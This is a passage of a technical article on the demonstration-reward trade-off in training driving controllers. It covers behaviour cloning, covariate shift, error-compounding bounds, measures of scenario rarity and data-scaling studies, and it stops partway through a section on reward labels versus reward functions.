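# The demonstration-reward trade-off: how reward signals gain value as data for a scenario becomes scarce

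## Background: learning from demonstrations, learning from rewards, and the claimed trade-off

The demonstration-reward trade-off is a claim about training controllers, the software that drives a car, moves a robot arm or flies an aircraft. A controller can learn by copying recordings of an expert, or by trial and error, using a number that scores how well each attempt went. The claim is that the score matters more for learning a given type of situation when there are fewer recordings of it. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) named the trade-off in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a paper from Waymo (Alphabet's self-driving company), Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

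### Copying an expert and learning from a score

A car is driving in the middle lane of a busy road when another vehicle swings in from the left, leaving a gap of only a few metres. This cut-in is an example of a scenario, a type of situation that recurs with different details, such as the speeds, the size of the gap and the curve of the road.

The state, s, is the information the controller has at one moment. For a driving system, that usually means the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the road layout, the traffic lights and the intended route. The action, a, is what the controller does next, such as applying a steering angle and an acceleration. A policy, π, is the learned rule that maps states to actions. It usually assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action. In the cut-in, for example, it might assign 70% to easing off, 25% to holding speed and 5% to swerving.

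Imitation learning trains the policy on demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert acting in a situation. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning: given the recorded state, predict the expert's action. Over a dataset D of recorded states and actions, the objective is

maximise over π:  E[ log π(a | s) ], averaged over (s, a) in D

If the recorded driver eased off, the policy above scores log 0.70 ≈ −0.36 at that moment. A policy that gave easing off only 5% would score about −3.0. The score doesn't depend on what happened afterwards. When a policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, the score depends only on the probability it gives to the expert's choice. The cloned policy that Lu and colleagues trained, for example, chose among 217 combinations of steering and acceleration. The first policy would get the same score whether its remaining 30% went to braking a little harder or to driving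 into the other car.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward signal R(s, a), a number that says how good an outcome or action was, whether or not an expert ever showed it. A very simple driving reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training favours those that lead to higher reward. The objective is the expected discounted reward:

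maximise over π:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Many algorithms use a value function, Q(s, a), which is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose that holding speed in the cut-in will certainly cause a collision fifteen steps later, and that easing off avoids it. With γ = 0.92, the value Lu and colleagues used, holding speed has Q = −0.92¹⁵ ≈ −0.29 and easing off has Q = 0. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to ease off, and the calculation uses no recordings of an expert. The discount factor also determines how much distant consequences matter, since the same collision fifty steps away would contribute only −0.015 to Q.

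### Open loop, closed loop and covariate shift

Behaviour cloning is an open-loop method. The policy makes predictions on recorded data, and its predictions do not affect which state comes next. On the road, the policy runs in closed loop, so if it brakes late, the car is closer to the vehicle in front in the next state.

That difference causes covariate shift, the mismatch that arises when a policy's errors take it to states the expert never visited. If the cloned car brakes slightly late in the cut-in, it ends up closer to the bumper than any recorded driver allowed. It has no examples of that state to guide its next prediction, so a second error becomes more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, and the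 loss at each step is at most 1, the extra loss over T steps can reach T²ε, because an error can happen at any of the T steps and spoil all the steps that remain. For ten seconds of driving at fifteen steps a second, T is 150. An error rate of one in a thousand then allows an extra loss of 22.5, compared with 0.15 if each error spoiled only its own step. In real driving the extra loss is usually smaller than this worst case, because a small error is often recoverable.

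Ross and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the policy drive, queries the expert for the right action in the states the policy reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. This works but requires an expert to be available to answer the queries.

Adversarial imitation avoids both that need and a hand-written reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL. The policy acts in a simulator while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. Training then adjusts the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. Because the target is the whole pattern of states and actions the expert produces, this method can correct the late-braking car. The discriminator marks the state near the bumper as unlike the expert's driving, and training corrects the earlier actions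 that led there.

Baram, Anschel and colleagues (2017) introduced MGAIL, a variant of GAIL, in *End-to-End Differentiable Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It adds a model of how actions change the state, so that training can trace the discriminator's output back through time with exact gradients. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) trained MGAIL on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco for *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, and found that it worked best when they added a cloning term. They also note that, in theory, GAIL's errors grow linearly with the length of the drive, while cloning's can grow quadratically.

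Reinforcement learning differs from cloning in that it adds a reward and trains in closed loop. If a reward-trained policy beats a cloned one, either difference could be the cause. MGAIL also trains in closed loop, but its discriminator measures only resemblance to the expert, so comparing a reward-trained policy with an MGAIL policy comes closer to isolating what the reward contributes.

### The claim and its premises

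Lu and colleagues state the trade-off in the caption of their first figure: as the data for a particular scenario decrease, "reward signals become more important for learning". The figure is a schematic, not a measured curve, with a few scenes standing for scenarios of different frequencies, and the caption cites no experiment. According to the paper's text, demonstrations supply an abundant learning signal without the need to design a reward, while reinforcement learning compensates for imitation's weaknesses in rare and difficult scenarios. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough*, the company's summary of the work, describes the limiting case, in which the policy has no demonstrations and can fall back on the reward. The paper's method, BC-SAC, adds the two signals in one objective, and Lu and colleagues tested it on scenarios of graded difficulty.

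"Trade-off" is a slightly loose word for this. Nobody has to give up demonstrations to get rewards. The idea is closer to substitution, with one signal making up for a shortage of the other. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion, though it is convenient to number the conclusion as a fourth premise, because any recommendation to use rewards for rare scenarios rests on it:

1. Imitation gives good behaviour in scenarios with plentiful demonstrations.
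2. Imitation gets worse in scenarios with few demonstrations.
3. A reward still gives usable guidance in scenarios with few demonstrations.
4. So the marginal value of the reward, meaning the improvement from adding it to imitation, rises as the frequency of the scenario falls.

Premise 1 has support, at least in easy conditions. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) cloned a small policy from about 3.3 hours of driving in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The policy then drove for hours without intervention, including on routes held out of training, although Kieto observed this and did not measure it formally. The car was also alone on the road. A few hours of recordings can be enough when little varies, which suggests that coverage matters rather than the raw number of demonstrations. Coverage is how well the demonstrations represent the states the policy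 will meet, including states it can handle by generalising from similar cases.

Ho and Ermon write that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, and they attribute this to compounding error. Their claim fits premise 2 as well as premise 1. However, it concerns the total amount of data for a task, and a driving policy with few recordings of cut-ins may still have thousands of hours of ordinary braking to learn from.

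Premise 3 is plausible because a reward is a formula, so a computer can work out whether two cars collided even in a cut-in that nobody recorded. But a policy learns from the reward only if it encounters the situation during training and tries more than one response, and if the reward ranks those responses sensibly.

Even if all three hold, premise 4 does not necessarily follow. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that imitation alone fails in 2% of ordinary merges and 10% of rare cut-ins, and that adding a reward lowers these rates to 1% and 9%. Imitation is good in the common case and worse in the rare one, and the reward helps in both. But it lowers both failure rates by the same one percentage point, and in relative terms it helps far more in ordinary merges, where it halves the failures. Premise 4 therefore needs the further assumption that the reward's guidance weakens more slowly than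 imitation does as recordings become scarce. It also needs to specify whether "more important" refers to an absolute or a relative improvement.

### Why neither signal seemed enough

The usual reason for using demonstrations is that good driving is hard to write down as a formula. For example, a parked car would score almost perfectly under a reward that only penalises collisions. Lu and colleagues warn that policies trained on rewards alone may be technically safe but unnatural, and may struggle to make progress where drivers have to coordinate with one another. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found several widespread patterns of bad design. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive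 framework for validating a driving reward, only manual checks of this kind.

Demonstrations show what competent drivers do but leave the reasons implicit. These drivers seldom crash, so the recordings contain few examples of what to avoid, and the cloning objective cannot mark a collision as worse than a slightly wide turn. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example, in which two trajectories can be equally far from the expert's even though one is smooth and the other includes needless hard braking.

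### Earlier hybrids

Researchers had combined the two signals well before 2022, but mostly to help reinforcement learning explore. If reward comes only on success, an agent that starts from scratch with random actions may never earn any. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, an agent trained on human play of Atari video games before it played by itself. Over the first million steps it outscored a strong agent without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) used 25 demonstrations per task to teach a simulated five-fingered hand. When the reward came only for a finished task, pure reinforcement learning made no progress on three of the four tasks,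 whereas the paper's method, DAPG, learned to pick up and move a ball in the equivalent of under six robot hours. DAPG multiplies the weight on the demonstrations by 0.95 at each training round, so imitation fades with training time, however rare or common the situation is. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) introduced TD3+BC, the exception among the well-known hybrids because it learns from a fixed dataset and does no exploration. Its estimates of Q are unreliable, and often too high, for actions missing from the data, so a cloning term keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. This is a problem for premise 3, because in this setting learning from reward is least reliable where data are missing. The premise seems to need a policy that can test its actions, which for driving means a simulator.

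Lu and colleagues sort these families of methods by the ingredients they use:

| Family | Demonstrations | Closed-loop training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL, MGAIL) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Offline reinforcement learning (TD3+BC) | Recorded behaviour, expert or not | No | Yes |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning (DQfD, DAPG, BC-SAC) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

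### The two-stage recipe

By 2026, driving researchers routinely combined imitation with other training signals, though more often in sequence than in a single objective. Yang and colleagues' survey describes a two-stage recipe in which a policy first learns basic competence by imitation and then goes through post-training, meaning any later refinement. *CLEAR* (2026) is a typical case. Its first stage produces a large model that plans a path and a speed from camera images. Its second stage keeps that plan as a starting point and trains a smaller correction to it with closed-loop reinforcement learning. When another car cuts in, for example, the imitated plan might hold speed and the correction might lower the target speed.

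Yang and colleagues' reasons for the second stage only partly overlap with the trade-off. They mention that the training data contain few recoveries from error. They also cite that small errors build up and that step-by-step labels fail to capture safety and comfort over a longer stretch, and both problems can also affect common scenarios. Post-training does not always involve a reward. The survey also counts copying a stronger teacher, learning from pairs of better and worse trajectories, and picking the best of several candidate plans while driving. It tabulates simulation benchmark results for 29 post-trained policies, 21 of which build on a foundation model, a large network that other developers had already trained on general data.

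## What "rare" means, and how imitation weakens as examples run out

Premise 2 of the argument is that imitation gets worse in scenarios with few demonstrations. Driving researchers usually call such scenarios "rare" or "long-tail", but they use these words for four different properties:

- Low frequency: the scenario seldom occurs, so p, the probability that a randomly drawn stretch of driving contains it, is small.
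- Poor coverage: the demonstrations represent the scenario's states badly, even allowing for generalisation.
- Difficulty: choosing well is hard even with plenty of examples, perhaps because nobody can tell what another driver intends.
- Severity: a wrong action does serious harm.

Only poor coverage is itself a shortage of examples. Low frequency often causes it, but difficulty and severity can occur without it.

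A truck painted in pink and green stripes appears in few recordings, but the right response to it is the same as for any other truck. If the policy receives other vehicles as positions, speeds and sizes, the paint isn't part of the state. The demonstrations therefore cover this case well despite its low frequency, and a reward has little to add. The paint could matter to a policy that works from camera images, for example if it looked like open road.

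A busy unprotected left turn, in which the car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, is the opposite case. City fleets record it constantly, but it remains hard because the driver has to guess whether an approaching car will slow down, and sometimes nothing in the scene shows whether it will. A reward might well help even though the scenario is common, which doesn't fit the simple version of the trade-off.

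A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van is both infrequent and severe. Braking is the obvious response once the pedestrian is visible, but whether it is enough depends on how fast the car was already going. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 14 metres from 50 km/h, not counting reaction time. A careful driver slows down before reaching the van, so the recordings mostly show slow approaches. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes this as a general bias in driving data, because the drivers and safety operators who record the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. How often a state occurs therefore depends on who is driving, and a policy that passes the van at 50 km/h can keep meeting a state that its expert almost never entered.

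| Case | Frequency | Coverage | Difficulty | Severity of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oddly painted truck | Low | Good, if the policy treats it as a truck | Low | As for any truck |
| Busy unprotected left turn | High | Good | High | High |
| Pedestrian from behind a van | Low | Poor at higher speeds | Low if the car is slow, high if it is fast | Very high |

### How researchers measure rarity

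The simplest measure is a frequency cut-off. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset of a thousand nine-second scenarios. It ranks driving conditions and manoeuvres by how often they occur in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, and classes those beyond the first 80% of cumulative frequency as long-tail. Night driving counts as long-tail because 88% of the nuScenes scenarios take place in daylight. Overtaking and lane changing also fall beyond the cut-off. But a fleet with 1,000 hours of recordings in those proportions would have 120 hours of night driving, so data for a long-tail condition isn't necessarily scarce.

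Other researchers score the contents of a scene. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, borrow a measure from text search called inverse document frequency. A language model first lists the elements in each image, such as a traffic light, a police officer or geese. An element e that appears in nₑ of N images then receives the rarity score

r(e) = log[ (N + α) / (nₑ + α) ]

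where α is a positive constant that keeps the score finite when nₑ is zero. With 200,000 images, roughly the size of their collection, and a small α, an element found in half of the images scores about 0.7 and an element found in only 20 of them scores about 9.2. The image's score is the sum over its elements, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the number of objects grows. Without that factor a crowded street could rank as rare just for containing many ordinary things. Mao and colleagues took the top 1.25% of images, about 2,500, and human reviewers cut these to the 1,000 most challenging and uncommon. Difficulty thus came back in at the last step.

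*TaCarla* (2026) applies a similar formula to text descriptions of simulated driving, but averages across words instead of summing and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Averaging has its own drawback, because the common words in a long description dilute the effect of one very rare element.

Both scores treat elements separately, so a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van gets a low score because pedestrians and parked vans are both common. The striped truck could get a high score if the description mentions its paint. Someone looking for places where imitation needs help would want the pedestrian case to score higher than the truck.

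*nuReasoning* (2026) handles the truck by requiring that the unusual element clearly change the car's behaviour, for instance by making it brake, wait or steer away. A language model reviews 30-second clips and counts only those that meet this condition as valuable long-tail data. It assesses rarity and safety separately, then gives each clip an overall score from 1 to 10. Clips with unusual sights that do not affect the driving get only 3 or 4.

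Another approach is to classify scenarios by how a policy performs in them. Lu and colleagues graded scenarios with a classifier that predicts whether a planner would have a collision or a near miss. Developers can also run the current policy and collect the scenarios in which it fails. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. From 23 scenario types, they picked two on which their model performed poorly and called them long-tailed. These measures mostly track how difficult a scenario is for a particular policy. The unprotected left turn would rank high, and the ranking would change as the policy improved.

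Some measures of rarity combine frequency, difficulty and danger. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's public dataset of long-tail driving, with other datasets by asking a language model for a rarity score from 0 to 100. The instructions defined rarity by complexity, risk and long-tail factors together. Such a score can help in choosing a demanding test set, but we can't tell from a high score whether the scene is infrequent, hard or dangerous.

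The measure closest to coverage comes from perception, the task of recognising objects, which precedes control. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) estimated how densely other examples surround an object in a detector's learned feature space. An object in a sparse region counts as rare because the model has little data to support its guess. They distinguish rare objects from hard ones, such as a car almost entirely hidden behind another, where the sensor data are ambiguous and more examples would not help. In their experiments, replacing many human labels with automatic ones made little difference for common vehicles, but average precision on large vehicles fell from about 60 to 44. Having people label the rare objects the method selected, about 3% of the remaining data, closed the gap. This supports premise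 2 when "few demonstrations" means poor coverage, although it concerns recognising vehicles rather than driving among them.

### How often a scenario is missing from the data

Suppose that each demonstration contains the scenario with probability p, independently of the others. One demonstration lacks it with probability 1 − p, so all N lack it with probability

P(no examples) = (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᵖᴺ

The expected number of examples is pN. For a million demonstrations, the results are:

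| Frequency p | Expected examples | Chance of none | Chance of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 2 in a billion | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0.005% | 46% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 90% | over 99.9% |

At p = 10⁻⁵, a million demonstrations will almost certainly include at least one example of the scenario, which is enough if the policy can learn from one. If it needs ten, because the speeds and gaps differ from case to case, a million demonstrations will include too few almost half the time. For a 95% chance of at least one example, a developer needs about 3/p demonstrations, and for at least ten, about 15.7/p. For a one-in-a-million scenario, that means 3 million and 15.7 million.

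The length of a demonstration matters too. If each one is a 30-second stretch of driving, a million of them make about 8,300 hours, and a one-in-a-million scenario turns up about once in that time. The long tail contains many such scenarios, so they can add up even if each seems negligible. If there were 10,000 scenario types (again an invented number), each with p = 10⁻⁶, they would together make up 1% of driving, and a million demonstrations would miss about 3,700 of them. The next stretch of driving would have a 0.37% chance of containing one of the missing types, which works out to about one every two and a quarter hours.

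Statisticians call this last quantity the missing mass, the total probability of everything absent from the sample. A scenario of frequency p contributes p(1 − p)ᴺ to it on average. This contribution is largest when p is close to 1/N, where it is about 1/(eN), with e ≈ 2.718. It is smaller for more frequent scenarios because they are almost certainly in the data, and for much less frequent ones because they hardly ever come up on the road.

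So premise 2 has two readings. Given that the scenario has occurred, the chance that the policy never saw an example of it rises towards 1 as p falls. Per hour of driving, however, failures due to missing examples peak when p is around 1/N and decline as p falls further. With a million demonstrations, a scenario at 10⁻⁷ is about two and a half times as likely to be absent from the data as one at 10⁻⁶, but contributes only a quarter as much to the missing mass. A developer may still reasonably care more about the less frequent scenario if it kills people.

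Real recordings are not independent, which usually makes the shortage of examples worse. A fleet may pass the same roadworks 500 times and get 500 versions of one lane closure. The way researchers count examples can also inflate N. In the Waymo study *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) cut 59.8 million run segments into 541 million overlapping training examples, about nine per segment, so the same cut-in can be counted several times. Even the segments alone far outnumber the million in the table. They would contain about 60 examples of a one-in-a-million scenario and about six of a one-in-ten-million scenario. For a one-in-a-hundred-million scenario, the chance of finding none would still be about 55%.

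### What an unseen state costs

The calculation so far gives the probability of having no example, but not how much performance suffers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) bounds that loss. In its setting, an episode such as a drive has H steps, and each step is spent in one of |S| possible states and earns a reward between 0 and 1. The learner has N complete expert episodes but never sees the rewards. The policy is a table with a separate entry for each state at each step, so an example in one state gives no information about any other.

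Suppose also that the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. If the data contain that state at that step, the cloned policy copies the action exactly, so loss can only start in states that no recorded episode visited at that step. The expert's probability of being in such a state is again the missing mass. Each state contributes at most about 1/(eN), so the total is at most of order |S|/N.

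The factor H² comes from adding up over the episode. At each step the policy has a chance of roughly |S|/N of reaching an unfamiliar state and choosing wrongly, so the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is about |S|t/N. In the worst case it never recovers and loses one unit of reward at every later step. The expected loss is then

Σₜ |S|t/N ≈ |S|H²/(2N), summed over t = 1, …, H

which is of order |S|H²/N. This is Ross and colleagues' T²ε bound with |S|/N in place of the error rate ε. With 1,000 states and a million episodes, |S|/N is one in a thousand, so over 150 steps the expression gives the same 22.5 as before. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so this figure indicates only scale.

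Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any learning algorithm, there is some problem on which its loss is at least of order |S|H²/N, capped at the maximum possible loss of H. The learner can only guess in states it has never seen, and the proof constructs a problem in which wrong guesses compound. Letting the learner query the expert during its own episodes, as in DAgger, doesn't improve this worst case, because N interactive episodes also leave some states unvisited.

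Knowing how actions change the state does help, because the learner can then work out how to get back to familiar states after a mistake. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with this knowledge, an efficient algorithm can reduce the loss to order |S|H³ᐟ²/N. With the numbers above, the expression falls from 22.5 to about 1.8 without any reward. A good simulator supplies much the same knowledge, so it might account for some of the improvement that people attribute to rewards.

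The same paper compares these rates with the best possible worst-case rate for learning from rewards alone, which is of order √(H³|S||A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions and N now counts trial episodes. Again ignoring constants, matching the value of 22.5 with the 217 actions of Lu and colleagues' policy would take about 1.4 billion trials, compared with a million demonstrations, so a demonstration is worth much more than a trial in this comparison. The case for rewards therefore depends on trials being easy to run and on developers being able to concentrate them on scenarios for which demonstrations hardly exist.

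### When errors stop compounding, and when they explode

The H² bound is pessimistic about long drives because it allows the expert to follow a different rule at every step. An example at step 40 is then useless at step 41. Real driving policies apply the same network throughout. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse this case for cloning with the log-probability objective from the previous section. For a deterministic expert, the loss is at most of order

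R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of expert episodes, R is the range of the total reward over an episode, and Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from. H has disappeared. If the only reward is −1 for a collision that ends the drive, then R is 1 however long the drive lasts. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the loss grows linearly with H instead of quadratically. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the theory: with rewards normalised for length, longer episodes did not increase the loss.

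The result requires the set Π to contain the expert's own policy, which may not hold if a human driver notices something that the car's sensors miss. If the expert acts randomly and every step can earn a reward, the quadratic dependence can return. Foster and colleagues remove the extra penalty for long episodes, but their bound still divides by n, so a shortage of demonstrations hurts as before. The bound also averages over everything the expert does, so a policy can meet it while failing every time in a scenario that makes up a millionth of the driving.

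Theoretical results are again discouraging for continuous actions such as steering and acceleration. Foster and colleagues' analysis relies on the policy matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time. That is feasible when the policy picks from a list, but a predicted steering angle will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error in execution can then be exponentially larger, as a function of H, than the error on the expert's data. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system naturally damps disturbances. For example, a deviation that grew by 5% per step would go from one centimetre to about 15 metres in 150 steps.

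The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, and the policy that stabilises one system destabilises the other. A learner that imitates accurately therefore risks instability in one of them. The theorem applies to simple policies, meaning smooth ones that are deterministic or add the same noise in every state. More complex policies can avoid this limitation. In simulations on such a system, ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly, whereas a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better. Executing four or eight predicted actions before observing the state again improved the results further.

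Simple cloning can also succeed if the expert's data include enough small deviations from its usual path, because the policy then has examples of how to correct them. A single recording of a scenario doesn't provide this variety, so the policy has to rely on corrections learned from other scenarios, if it can generalise that far.

### Can generalisation and more data fill the tail?

The obvious objection to the counting argument is that neural networks, unlike lookup tables, can generalise to scenarios they haven't seen. A policy that has learned to brake for cyclists and steer round parked cars may cope with a cyclist swerving round a parked car, even without a recording of one. Many rare scenarios are combinations like this. *Dash2Sim* (2026) gives the example of roadworks, where cones and temporary signs, lane closures that contradict the map, and workers directing traffic by hand can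 all occur together.

Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation. They had about 4 million demonstrations from over 30,000 hours of real driving, and removed two of the 23 scenario types from training. The two types were steering round an obstacle on a motorway and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations of the remaining types, the policy's predictions were clearly worse on the missing types than on similar ones. With 2 million, the gap had narrowed sharply, and the motorway type even had a lower error than some types that were in the training data. They attribute this to the model learning fast driving and slow manoeuvres round obstacles separately and then combining them.

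This is good evidence against treating frequency as coverage, since a scenario with no demonstrations can still have decent coverage. It's weaker evidence that the policy would drive safely, because the test was open loop and measured only the average distance between the predicted and recorded trajectories. The missing scenario types also resembled others in the data, which may not be true of the strangest events on the road.

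A second experiment in the same paper kept the total at 2 million demonstrations but raised the number from two scenario types that the model handled poorly:

| Scenario type (the study's label) | Demonstrations of the type | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| DOWN_SUBROAD_LC | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
| SUBROAD_TO_MAINROAD_HIGHWAY | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

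More examples of a scenario reduced the error in that scenario, as premise 2 predicts. For the merge onto a main road, about 1,900 extra demonstrations cut the error by roughly a quarter. In the study's power law, average open-loop error is proportional to the amount of data raised to −0.188, so cutting the average error by 23% would require quadrupling the whole dataset. But the two scenario types in the table started with almost identical errors, although one had nearly eight times as many demonstrations as the other. The number of examples therefore isn't the only thing that determines performance. Differences in difficulty or in help from related scenarios could account for the rest.

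Targeted collection of this kind is also the main alternative to adding a reward, but it works only for scenarios that a fleet has already encountered. In one set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles, Xu and colleagues' automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles as long-tail, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly one useful mile in 3,100, spread over eleven categories. *Dash2Sim* points out that each additional hour of fleet driving mostly yields scenarios that are already common, so finding each new rare one takes more and more driving.

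Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured these diminishing returns in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies by behavior cloning on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving, of which 91.8% was lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. Error fell fastest in lane keeping and more slowly in lane changes. For their smaller model, the fitted curve implied that reducing the overall error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% reduction about 29,000 and a 5% reduction about 273,000. The model's size was part of the problem, since a larger network matched its best overall result with about 3,000 hours of data, and the reduction in data needed was greatest for lane changes. More data and a larger model together are therefore a stronger alternative to rewards than more data alone.

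Even so, a manoeuvre that fills 3% of the recordings is far from rare. If a scenario occurs in one of every million 30-second stretches, an extra 273,000 hours would add about 33 examples of it, and 4,000 hours would more likely than not add none. Zheng and colleagues' poorly handled merge, with 643 examples in 2 million, was hundreds of times more common. Such rare scenarios barely affect average error. A random test set of 1,300 demonstrations, the number in their open-loop evaluation, has only about a 1.3% chance of including a scenario with p = 10⁻⁵.

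Baniodeh and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that imitation improves with scale. They trained policies on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers and tested them in closed loop, in a simulator where some of the other road users could react. Failures decreased steadily as they spent more computation on training, enlarging the model and the dataset together. Failures included collisions and making much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The test scenarios were chosen for interest and diversity, so the improvement was not confined to empty roads, although the researchers note that less interesting behaviour, such as driving straight, dominates the training data. The results show that large-scale imitation can keep improving in closed loop, which weakens any claim that it has already reached its limit. But the study does not break the results down by how rare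 each scenario was, so it does not show how quickly imitation improves on one-in-a-million scenarios.

Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on the movements of other road users, without the Waymo car's own trajectory, and found that ten miles of observed driving were worth two to three miles of demonstrated driving. A fleet therefore also gathers examples of cut-ins that happen to other cars. However, the estimate comes from average prediction error, and the observed vehicles were all near the recording car, so the ratio may not hold for unusual events.

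The smaller studies found less benefit from more data in closed loop. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, efficiency and navigation kept improving with more data, but the gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Naumann and colleagues tested their policies on two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane. The average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area stopped increasing at about one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. Differences between real and simulated camera images may partly explain this plateau, although image augmentation did not remove it.

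That last result is a problem for premise 1, that imitation works where demonstrations are plentiful. Lane keeping was by far the most common activity in the training data, yet the policies still failed at it within about a kilometre. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to covariate shift, since the recordings contain a lot of driving in the middle of the lane and very little recovery from its edge. These poorly covered states were part of the most common scenario, so measuring how often scenarios occur would not have revealed them.

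## What a reward adds where demonstrations are missing

Suppose a fleet has only one ten-second recording of a cut-in at motorway speed. At fifteen steps a second, behaviour cloning gets 150 state-action pairs from it, but they all lie on the single path that one driver took in response to one gap. A developer who also has a simulator and a reward can load the start of the recording and let the policy drive on from there thousands of times. The policy might brake early, brake late or change lanes in different attempts. The reward scores every attempt, including crashes that would never appear in a careful driver's recordings.

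This asymmetry is the main argument for premise 3, that a reward still gives usable guidance in scenarios with few demonstrations. The argument depends on having a simulator that can start from the recorded state and a reward that can score attempts nobody recorded.

### One recording, many attempts

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme example. The player crosses a series of rooms, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. An agent that acts at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent using a single recorded game of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500 points.

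Salimans and Chen used the recording as a list of starting points rather than training the agent to copy its actions. Early in training, every attempt began near the end of the recording, where a few correct moves were enough to match the recorded score. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched it, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, until attempts began at the start of the game. The finished agent scored 74,500, partly by picking up diamonds that the recorded player had left behind. It also used a key that reappears after a while, a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen hadn't known about.

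The benefit of working backwards is easier to see in a simpler problem, a walk along a cliff. At each of N steps, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it over the edge, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that always starts at the beginning and acts at random needs about 2ᴺ steps to first reach the reward, or about a million for N = 20. If the starting point instead moves back gradually from the end, the agent has to learn only one new action at a time, and the total number of steps grows with N², which is 400 for N = 20.

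Training took about 50 billion frames, or roughly 26 years of play at 60 frames a second, and used 128 graphics processors for two weeks. The agent was also brittle. When the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. The method worked much worse on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

Thousands of simulated attempts from one recording show what happens after different actions, but they are less useful than thousands of recordings because they all begin in similar states. A developer can vary the speeds and the gap in the cut-in, but the simulation then has to predict how the other driver would have responded. In log replay, the simplest kind of driving simulation, other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react.

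### Reward labels and reward functions

A reward can take two forms, and premise 3 holds for only one of them. A reward label is a number stored with a recorded step, next to the state, the action and the state that followed. A reward function can score any step, including one a policy has just taken in a simulator. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, usually has only the labels.

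If the reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, every label in the recorded cut-in is 0, because the driver eased off and there was no collision. If the other recordings contain no collisions either, every label in the dataset is 0, and the labels don't favour easing off over holding speed. A more detailed reward, such as a penalty for following too closely, would make the labels vary, but still only for actions that some driver took.

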